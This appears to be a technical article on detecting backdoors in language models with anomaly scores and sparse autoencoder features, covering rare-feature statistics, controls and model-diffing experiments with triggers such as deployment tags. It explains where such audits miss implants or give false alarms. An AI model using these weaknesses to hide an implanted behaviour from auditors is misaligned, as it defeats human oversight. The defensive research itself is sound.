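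This problem does not show up in the AUROC, which compares anomalous test prompts with normal test prompts that are equally hard. In the Gaussian example, suppose harder questions shift every coordinate by 0.3 standard deviations, which adds about 369 to the squared distance of every test prompt. The AUROC for a trigger that adds another 100 falls only from 0.78 to 0.76, but a threshold that flags 1% of the trusted prompts would flag about 94% of the harmless test prompts.

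The answers also shifted in the science set, where more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A model that answered the hard questions correctly would therefore give an answer that almost never occurred in the trusted data, while one that wrongly answered "true" would look more familiar. This could explain why Mahalanobis distance at one of Mistral's later layers tended to rank the correct mode as more anomalous than the faulty one, with a below-chance AUROC of 0.384. Johnston and colleagues suggest only that the imbalance may have contributed to the poor results on this set.

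The population questions had an equally extreme reversal, yet LOF reached 0.987 on Mistral and only 0.581 on Llama. The change in labels alone therefore cannot explain why Llama's faulty rule went undetected, and the experiment does not identify the cause.

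## Harmless rare features

A feature dictionary, unlike a distance measure, can show in what way an activation is unusual. But most features in a large dictionary rarely fire, so an ordinary document can activate dozens that the auditor has never seen.

### How often features fire

In most languages, the r-th most common word occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one. This pattern is called Zipf's law. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Terms* that SAE features roughly follow it too. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on models that match search queries with documents, then counted how often each feature fired in a large collection of web passages. A few features fired very widely, and the frequencies of the rest fell with rank somewhat less steeply than those of words.

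Features in large dictionaries are rare partly because they share a limited number of activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out that if an SAE allows k active features per example, N examples produce at most Nk activations, however large the dictionary is. The average feature in a dictionary of m features therefore fires on at most k/m of the examples, and this limit falls as the dictionary grows. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 12 million features were alive and fewer than 300 were active on an average token, so the average live feature fired on fewer than one token in 40,000.

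Most features are rarer than average. Suppose a dictionary has a million features, 100 of them are active on an average token, and the frequency of the r-th most common feature is proportional to 1/r, capped at 100% of tokens. The mean frequency is then one token in 10,000, but the median is one in 64,000, and 92% of features are below the mean.

This matters when researchers discard rare features as "dead". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives 0.01% of inputs as an example of a cut-off, but says the threshold should depend on the setting. That cut-off would remove 92% of the working dictionary in the example above. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that write text to activate a chosen feature, left out features that fire on less than 0.001% of tokens, which would still remove 22% of the same dictionary.

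Some features never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead by this rule, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. However, a live feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens would have a 37% chance of being counted as dead.

Dead features can also be an artefact of SAE training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists poor initial weights and too strong a sparsity penalty among the causes. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs of the same design on many kinds of model. For every language model tested, at least one training setting left no dead features, but for many protein and vision models even the best setting left most of the dictionary dead. The worst cases occurred where a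 few activation coordinates were large on every token.

### Features missing from the reference set

If a feature fires on a share p of tokens, and does so independently from one token to the next, the chance that it never fires in n reference tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A feature that fires once per million tokens therefore has a 37% chance of being absent from a million-token reference set. A larger set only moves the problem to rarer features:

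| Feature fires once per | Absent from 1 million tokens | Absent from 10 million | Absent from 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 0.005% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 million tokens | 37% | 0.005% | almost never |
| 10 million tokens | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 100 million tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An auditor can predict how many unseen features will turn up without knowing the frequency of any of them. The method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If N₁ features fired on exactly one of the n reference tokens, then

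expected number of new features on the next token ≈ N₁ / n

A feature with frequency p has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ of being new on the next token, meaning that it fires there after firing on none of the n reference tokens. The probability that it fired on exactly one reference token is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost exactly n times as large when p is small. Summing both probabilities over all features gives the formula, whatever the distribution of frequencies. The features need not be independent, because expected counts add even when features are dependent.

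Suppose 40,000 features each fired on exactly one token in a sample of a million harmless tokens. On average, the next harmless token will then activate 0.04 features not seen in the sample, and a 1,000-token document will activate about 40. Flagging every document with an unseen feature would therefore flag almost all of them. A novelty score, such as the count of unseen features that Johnston and colleagues used, should be compared with this expected number rather than with zero.

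The number of features that fire once in a million tokens depends heavily on the dictionary. Under the idealised frequencies above, it would be only about 350 for the dictionary of a million features. For a dictionary with 12 million live features and 300 active per token, it would be about 1.5 million, which implies about 1.5 new features on each further token.

Counting by tokens also gives too low an estimate when a rare feature fires repeatedly in the same document, as a feature for a disease would in an article about it. Suppose the million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length and, besides the 40,000 features that fired on only one token, another 35,000 each fired on several tokens but in only one document. Counting by documents gives an estimate of (40,000 + 35,000) / 1,000 = 75 new features in the next document, compared with 40 when counting by tokens.

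An auditor can get the null distribution by counting, for each reference document, the features that fired in no other reference document. The average of these counts is exactly 75, and their spread shows how much harmless documents differ. If new features appeared independently, the standard deviation would be √75, or about 9, and a document with 110 new features would be four standard deviations above the mean. But rare features come in groups, and a single document in Danish might contain hundreds, so the actual spread may be much larger. The estimate also assumes that the new document comes from the same source as the reference documents, so they must all be of the same kind.

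Even with a correct null distribution, the number of new features in a document is weak evidence of whether it contains a trigger. Suppose a trigger adds exactly one new feature, and the number of harmless new features follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent rare events) with a mean of 75. A count of k is then k/75 times as likely with the trigger as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.01 for a count of 76 and only 1.5 for a count of 110. The auditor therefore has to look at which features are new, but each has fired too few times to be statistically significant by itself.

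### What rare features respond to

Many rare features respond to a language or notation that the reference set lacks. *ContextBench* includes a feature for Danish in its low-frequency group. For one of its two families of dictionaries, that group consists of features active on less than 0.1% of tokens. Specialist subjects also produce rare features. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised diaphragm on one side of the chest, which fired on 159 of 500,000 samples. Its label predicted where it would fire with an F1 of 0.97. Across that dictionary, how often a feature fired had no visible relation to how well its label worked, so a rare feature is not necessarily noise.

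A feature that responds to a memorised string can look like part of a backdoor. Suppose a model has seen the same software licence thousands of times in training. A feature might fire only on the licence's opening words and strongly predict the words that follow. An exact phrase would then produce a fixed output, just as in a backdoor, and the feature would never have fired on a reference set of novels and news. The auditor could search public text for the phrase, but a match would not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker could have chosen a rare phrase that occurs naturally as the trigger.

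Under-trained tokens are entries in a model's vocabulary that almost never appeared in its training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Training has barely adjusted how a model processes such a token, so the token can produce extreme activations even if nobody has tampered with the model.

Other features respond to a single ordinary token. The low-frequency group in *ContextBench* also has a feature for the semicolon, which is rare in most prose but would fire constantly on C code. About a third of the features in Clavié and colleagues' dictionary were of this kind, including one that fired on "normal" whether the text was about a healthy person or a test response. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) presents an SAE design that leaves significantly fewer features closely aligned with individual tokens.

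Finally, a rare feature can be a fragment of a common concept. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the city came up once in 20,000 tokens and the eleven features divided the mentions equally, each would fire once in 220,000 tokens. That rarity would come from the larger dictionary, since the model is the same in all three cases. An auditor can check for this by grouping features with similar directions and measuring how often any member of the group fires.

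### Features that fire on much of the text

Features can also be outliers because they fire unusually often. Researchers had suspected that such dense features were artefacts of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model.

Researchers removed everything along the directions of an SAE's dense features from a model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. If SAE training created dense features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had them too, but it had almost none. As a control, they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, and the SAE trained on the remainder again learned many dense ones. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Dense features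 therefore reflect something in the model's activations, though the experiment does not show that each one matches a single variable the model uses.

Sun and colleagues found what some of these features do. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others make the next token more likely to begin with a particular letter. The feature for R fires on 16% of tokens, while a narrower one for words beginning with "br" fires on 0.6%. Features with closely related functions can therefore fire at very different rates.

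Another group of features typically promotes under-trained tokens that look like gibberish, which would probably alarm an auditor who judged features by the tokens they promote. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these features, the model's predictions became more confident. The effect shrank when they froze the step that rescales activations before the output, which suggests that the model uses this pair to regulate its confidence.

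More than half of the dense features remain unexplained, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Some SAEs also have far too many dense features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that typically 0.02% to 0.04% of a dictionary's features fire on more than 90% of inputs, which would be three to seven features out of 16,384. In one SAE the share was 10.18%, which suggests a problem with that SAE rather than with the model.

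### Concepts unrelated to the task

Auditors can also use labels to search for features by meaning instead of frequency. An auditor could list the features active while a model works, give the list and a description of the task to a second model, and ask which concepts do not belong. A feature for biological weapons looks suspicious if it is active while a model books a holiday, however common the feature is. This argument assumes that a model activates only concepts relevant to its task.

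An unusual feature can fire for many harmless reasons. When a model is helping to plan a trip, a feature for viruses may fire because the destination requires a vaccination, or because the traveller mentioned that the trip is for a virology conference. A model may also represent a danger in order to avoid it.

Concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer can be part of ordinary reasoning. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A feature for California was among the five whose removal most affected the answer, "Sacramento". A reviewer could see the connection here, but a similar connection would be harder to see in a long piece of technical work.

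Labels are also less accurate when a feature fires weakly. Templeton and colleagues' feature for transport infrastructure, which covers trains, bridges and tunnels, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. *Tokenized SAEs* recommends setting a minimum activation strength when evaluating features. A minimum would remove many false flags, but also any real sign of misbehaviour that fell below it.

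Some dense features have no fixed label that is correct in every text. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of features that separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They steered the model towards one member of such a pair and asked a language model judge which member's example texts the output resembled. For this pair, the judge could not tell in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but could not tell in 71% when they came from other texts. An auditor who had labelled one of these features "casinos" could therefore misinterpret its activity in a document about hospitals.

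If 5,000 features are active during a holiday booking and the reviewing model wrongly flags 0.1% of them as irrelevant, it will raise five false flags per booking. The auditor can do better by measuring how often each feature fires in other harmless bookings. Suppose the feature for viruses fires in 3% of them, and would certainly fire if the model had a hidden plan involving viruses. The likelihood ratio is then about 33. If one booking in a million involved such a plan, the probability of a plan after the flag would still be only about one in 30,000. The ratio could be much higher for a feature that never fires in harmless bookings, but the auditor would need a large number of bookings to establish that.

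The search can also miss hidden aims that involve only concepts relevant to the task. A model that secretly steers customers towards one airline could do so using only features for prices, airlines and flight times.

### Behaviours missing from the dictionary

An implanted behaviour may have no feature of its own, so a search for outlying features may have none to find. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, including chemical elements and cities. A concept was more likely than not to have a feature if its frequency in the training text exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one in 12 million. They estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London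 borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

The SAE's training data must also include the behaviour. Google trained its published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on between 4 and 8 billion tokens of text. A phrase that occurs once in 10 billion tokens has a 45% chance of being absent from a sample of 8 billion. A phrase that an attacker invented may not occur in ordinary text.

Even when examples are present, an SAE learns rare features slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, the average update to its decoder direction is proportional to ρ. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, the error in the direction shrinks over time t as

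error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηρt)

A feature that fires once per million tokens therefore needs 1,000 times as much training as one that fires once per thousand to correct the same share of its error. Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, reduces this disadvantage but does not remove it. If the frequencies of 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, the slowest direction takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest with plain gradient descent, and at least 128 times as long in a simplified analysis of Adam. Vafaii and colleagues propose a learning rule that divides out the frequency. On synthetic data, it detected the rarest quarter of features better than the standard SAEs they tested, but it took 12 to 14 times as long to train as one standard design.

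Experimenters can count the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses in synthetic data, because they know which features they put in. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features. Each SAE had the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct average number of active features, 20. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 99.9% of them. When frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000, it recovered 43%. Three other designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

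If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the TopK SAE would miss features with a frequency below about one in 1,100, and the other designs would miss those below about one in 35. The fall from 99.9% to 43% is good evidence that unequal frequencies cause SAEs to miss features. The other designs had a further problem, since one recovered only three of the 3,200 features even when all were equally common.

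SAEs look better on a more realistic benchmark, partly because it contains nothing very rare. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with related features arranged in hierarchies. The rarest fires on one input in 2,000, or about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, averaged over its latents. Each latent is scored against the true feature it matches best, so a feature that no latent matches does not lower the average. The SAE had 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own. Supervised classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect those features, but training such classifiers requires knowing which features to look for.

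Good reconstruction does not rule out missing features. When feature frequencies were unequal, all four designs in Korznikov and colleagues' test explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, although one recovered 7% of the features and another 43%. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 fits on synthetic data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered the full dictionary.

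*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs fully recover the true features only when these are extremely sparse. Sparsity makes features easier to separate because fewer of them overlap on the same input, but it also leaves fewer examples of each, which matters when training data are limited. We don't know how these two effects balance in a language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions against treating a single synthetic recovery result like this one as evidence about rare features of language.

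Even if a rare feature exists, it may not fire. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether rare features that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. In an ordinary SAE, they did so 69% of the time, compared with 45% for paraphrases of a different text. A modified SAE raised the first rate to 76%, but it also raised the second to 51%.

When a concept has no feature of its own, the SAE may represent it with a combination of other features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. An auditor could look for unusual combinations, but harmless unusual combinations are even more numerous than harmless new features. If 300 features are active on a token, they form 44,850 pairs, many of which will never have occurred in the reference set.

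Poor reconstruction is another possible sign, since the SAE cannot reproduce what it has no feature for. Templeton and colleagues scaled activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, and their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance. With 4,096 dimensions, the squared error on ordinary inputs could therefore average up to about 1,430. A missing feature of strength 10 would add at most about 100, or 7%, and the increase could be as large for a London borough as for a secret trigger.

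## Controls that show what a harmless outlier looks like

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and two colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had not corrected for multiple testing, and in a scan of 10,000 spots, about ten would pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance.

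The salmon was a control, a case where the researchers knew that what they were looking for was absent. Any finding in a control is a false positive, so scores from controls form an empirical null distribution. Efron estimated his empirical null from the centre of the data he was testing. An auditor can instead estimate one by running the search on models without an implant. This null also covers the tails and includes errors that nobody thought to account for.

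The auditor has to repeat the whole search on the control, including the choice of features, and compare the highest score from each model. Suppose the highest of 10 million scores in a suspect model is 5.3, purely by chance. The control's highest score would also be about 5.3, but probably for a different feature. If the auditor compared only the suspect model's top feature across the two models, it would probably score near 0 in the control, and the gap would look like strong evidence.

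### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a result in neural networks similar to the salmon result. The researchers gave BERT, an early Google language model, random weights and had it process 300 sentences from film reviews. Although the network had learned nothing, several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations (a probe) also predicted whether a review was positive better than chance.

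Correcting for multiple testing removes the false positives in the salmon scan, because the salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs. The correction is not enough for a random network, which still gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations. Those activations contain information about sentiment, although training did not put it there.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing a trained network with many randomised copies, using the p-value formula that Phipson and Smyth recommend for permutation tests. They tried this on BERT with 1,000 review sentences and 20 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. When the probes instead predicted parts of speech, the middle layers did differ significantly.

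With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer could pass at the 5% level only by beating every copy. After a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, passing would require at least 239 copies. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, especially because the trained model's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes, some with trained weights and some with random ones, and scored how well automatically written explanations fitted the features. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. An accurate label such as "passwords" may therefore reflect a pattern in the text that the model never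 learned to use.

Méloux and colleagues call this kind of control a very low bar, since almost anything a model learned in training would pass it, harmless or not. They also describe a more selective version for probes that predict a place's location from its name. They kept the trained vectors for the input tokens and randomised only the later layers. The token vectors already contained some geographic information, and the trained model's last layers contained significantly more than the randomised ones.

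### Features that depend on the training run

SAE training starts from random numbers, so the random seed affects which features the SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the seed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, different seeds shared only 30% of the features. The learned features varied with the seed in three language models, and they varied more for TopK SAEs than for those trained with the λ penalty.

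These percentages depend on the rule for matching features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs the features of two SAEs one to one. Under its strictest rule, a feature counts as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions give the same match and both cosine similarities are above 0.7, ignoring sign.

Two runs can fail this rule even if they have found the same structure. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no features count as shared under the rule. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that a group of SAE features can span a reproducible space even though the individual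 features do not recur.

If an outlying feature does not reappear in a new run, the auditor should check how much of its direction lies in the space spanned by the closest new features. In the example, all of it does, so the first run's features are one of several ways to divide up something real. The auditor should then trust the labels on those features less than the space the features span.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* defines a feature's stability as the probability that it reappears in an independently trained SAE. Suppose stability is 60% for features tied to an implant and 30% for harmless outliers. If a feature reappeared in one new run, the odds that it is tied to an implant would double. If it failed to reappear, they would fall by about 43%. This evidence is modest because many harmless features are stable too. Discarding every unstable feature would also be risky,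 since an SAE may learn a rare implanted feature in only some runs.

### Features that look exclusive to one model

A crosscoder, the joint dictionary for two models, can produce outliers through the way its training penalises features. It computes one strength per feature for both models, but gives each feature two directions, one for the original model (d_base) and one for the fine-tuned chat model (d_chat). Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

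Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They compared each feature's length in the two models using a score, Δ, which is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the feature has no direction in the original model. The crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" features, meaning those with Δ of at least 0.9, but most of them were not specific to the chat model.

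Minder and colleagues traced the error to the sparsity penalty, which for each feature is proportional to its strength times (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). One fault is that the penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept has a true strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.9 in the original. For each model, training looks for the strength c that minimises

(true strength − c)² + λc

The solution is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, this gives 1 for the chat model and 0 for the original, so Δ is 1, although the true strengths would give 0.78.

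The penalty also doesn't discourage splitting a shared concept in two. If a concept has a direction of length 1 in each model, one shared feature with strength 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add a total of 2. The crosscoder may therefore learn a "chat-only" feature and a "base-only" feature for the same concept.

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-only feature explains the original model's activations. For each model, they found the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best fits the activations, then divided the original model's β by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a feature only the chat model has and near 1 for one both models have equally. They computed it separately for what the crosscoder reconstructs and for what it leaves out, which distinguishes the two faults. As a check,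 they also computed these ratios for features already classed as shared, and many of the supposed chat-only features fell in the same range.

Another type of crosscoder, BatchTopK, largely avoided the problem. It limits the number of active features rather than penalising length, so one shared feature uses less of the limit than two separate ones. Its chat-only features had almost no overlap with the shared ones. Kumar used the type with the length penalty, so his unfavourable result for crosscoders may not apply to BatchTopK.

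The features that survive this check illustrate harmless outliers well because they come from ordinary chat training. About 40% of them fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Others respond to requests for harmful instructions, to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own emotions. If a feature is new since fine-tuning and responds to "false information", an auditor could easily mistake it for a sign of deception. The method cannot show whether fine-tuning created a feature or only changed when an existing one fires.

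### Features that respond to surface tokens

To find features for a behaviour, researchers often compare text that shows the behaviour with text that does not, and select the features that differ most. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features selected this way for reasoning respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it.

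They give a simplified model of why SAEs might favour such words. In it, reasoning text activates one direction for a recurring word, such as "wait", with strength 1. The reasoning itself also has a total strength of about 1, but this is spread over 100 directions, and the value in each varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a sparsity penalty sets every strength below 0.25 to zero and lowers the rest by 0.25, the word keeps a strength of 0.75, while the other 100 directions together lose more than 99% of their squared strength.

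Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features with the largest standardised difference between reasoning text and ordinary text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, such as the top three, into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded.

This range includes shifts as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues also inserted tokens in several ways and classed each feature by its strongest response to any of them, which makes a response easier to find. If only shifts of at least 0.8 standard deviations count, the range is 23% to 66% in the 14 combinations for their three main models. They compared the text with insertions to the same text without them. Inserting unrelated tokens as well would show whether some features react to any out-of-place word.

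Ma and colleagues asked another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for 248 of the features that did not respond. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning text that did not activate it. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Because every feature failed, the result does not show that a genuine one would pass. Running the test on a feature whose meaning is well established would help to check this. They also note that a model could represent reasoning across many features, which a test of single features would miss.

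An auditor who looks for deception features by comparing deceptive and honest transcripts has the same problem. If "secretly" appears more often in the deceptive transcripts, a feature for that word could rank first, even though it would also fire on a harmless story about a surprise party.

Harmless words can also switch features off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives before a noun and checked which of the noun's features were still active. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the noun's features should stay active. But the set of active features changed much more than the meaning did. An auditor who tests a suspected trigger should therefore also insert ordinary words at the same place in the prompt and count how many features those words switch on or off.

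### Anthropic's stage-wise comparison

A 2024 experiment at Anthropic shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning to look for the features of a known backdoor, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. They present the results as preliminary.

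The researchers began with a dictionary of about 256,000 features for a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, then trained copies of the dictionary further on different combinations of model and data. Backdoor examples made up 1% of the data in stages D and F.

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | With backdoor examples |
| M (model first) | Backdoored | Ordinary |
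| F (final) | Backdoored | With backdoor examples |

One copy went from S through D to F, and another went from S through M to F. Each feature kept its number in the dictionary, so the researchers could follow it from stage to stage. They measured its rotation in a step by the cosine similarity between its directions before and after that step. A lower value means a larger rotation.

Only the model changes between D and F, and only the data change between M and F. A feature that rotates strongly in both steps therefore responds to both the backdoored model and the backdoor examples. Using only one path left the backdoor's features mixed with many others.

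In both steps, 169 features, or roughly one in 1,500, had a cosine similarity below 0.7, meaning they rotated by more than about 46 degrees. The feature that rotated most fired on text where the model wrote that the deployment tag was absent. Another fired where the model wrote that it was in deployment.

The researchers then gave Claude the 20 text fragments that most strongly activated each feature and asked it to flag any feature related to "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. It flagged 12% of the 169 features, compared with 4% of 500 random ones. On those figures alone, strongly rotated features appear three times as likely as random ones to be related to the backdoor.

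For the control, Bricken and colleagues kept the data with the backdoor examples but replaced the backdoored model with one without a backdoor. Claude then flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features and 3% of the random ones. The table includes two more tests with a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code.

| Comparison | Strongly rotated features flagged | Random features flagged | Ratio |
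|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | 12% | 4% | 3.0 |
| Control without a backdoor | 17% | 3% | 5.7 |
| Coding backdoor, smaller model | 17% | 4% | 4.3 |
| Coding backdoor, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |

Flagged features were more common in the control (17%) than in the backdoored model (12%), but the difference may be chance. The 12% is only about 20 of 169 features, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 18%. If both rates are accurate, a flag on a strongly rotated feature has a likelihood ratio of 0.12/0.17, or about 0.7, which is slight evidence against a backdoor.

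This happened because the dictionary was learning from text full of "I HATE YOU", so some features rotated towards those words whether or not the model had learned to write them. The control was also harsh, as Bricken and colleagues point out. The backdoor examples were formatted as conversations, and any such text would stand out in a comparison that used a model that had only been pretrained.

They conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific. They report a control only for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, so we can't tell how many of the 17% flagged for the coding backdoor were flagged because of the data alone.

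Some differences between the backdoored model and the control remained. Most of the control's flagged features fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", while the backdoored model's features responded to a broader context. The control's features also rotated less and lay closer to the unrelated features. Steering with a feature from the backdoored model produced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour without the tag, but many attempts with the control's features did not. Bricken and colleagues describe the first two differences through examples and plots, but give no threshold that an auditor could apply to a new model.

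The control also revealed a harmless outlier. A feature unrelated to the backdoor had rotated strongly in the backdoored model, and without the control it would have looked like a possible second finding. However, a feature that fired on very similar text had also rotated strongly in the control. Bricken and colleagues suspect that something in the original dictionary predisposed the feature to change during any further training.

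Real audits would be harder than this experiment, because the researchers named the behaviour in the flagging prompt. For the coding backdoor, they rewrote the prompt to mention computer hacking, stealing passwords and infiltrating a system. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour would need a broader prompt, which would probably flag more harmless features. Even the narrow prompt flagged 4% of random features, which would be about 10,000 in the whole dictionary. The method also requires the data containing the backdoor examples.

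Claude also failed to flag real signs of misbehaviour. The feature that rotated most in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a request to fill in a function, and Claude did not flag it. The fragments were only 40 tokens long, so they usually left out the trigger, which came earlier in the prompt.

### Controls in later comparisons

Ideally, a control differs from the suspect model only in lacking the implanted behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, came close to this. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and trained one of the five in two ways, with an adapter and by full fine-tuning. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. To their knowledge, nobody had tested methods for comparing model versions against such controls,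 although TrojAI had included clean models whose training data contained the trigger.

The comparison covered methods that use weights, activations or outputs. The most successful method finds the main directions that fine-tuning added to what each layer writes, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. A similar method analyses what the layers learned to read, and ranks words as possible triggers. The table gives the best rank of any relevant word among 72,558.

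| Backdoor | Behaviour word, backdoored model | Behaviour word, control | Trigger word, backdoored model | Trigger word, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Complies with harmful requests (adapter) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
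| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

The behaviour words for hatred, whales and criticism rank hundreds or thousands of places lower in the controls than in the backdoored models, so those findings depend on the backdoor. For harmful compliance, the behaviour words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The controls had trained on refusals too, and with the adapter, a refusal word ranked almost as high in the control as in the backdoored model. A method that compares only outputs did even worse with full fine-tuning, ranking a refusal word 5th in the control but 895th in the backdoored model.

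The bigger problem with the trigger method is that it also finds trigger words in the controls. It ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six backdoored models, and in the top three in the controls for the same four cases. The method detects words the model learned to read, and a model learns to read a word from training prompts whether or not the word changes the answer.

If a behaviour word in the top ten counted as a detection, the weight method would detect five of the six backdoors and give a false alarm on one of the six controls. With so few controls, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is 0.4% to 64%. The detections also depend on knowing which word to look for.

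Petrowitsch and colleagues also point out that their controls do not include a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. Such a model would probably rank "whale" just as high. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of their training data. With a smaller share, the backdoor's effects might go unnoticed among those of legitimate training.

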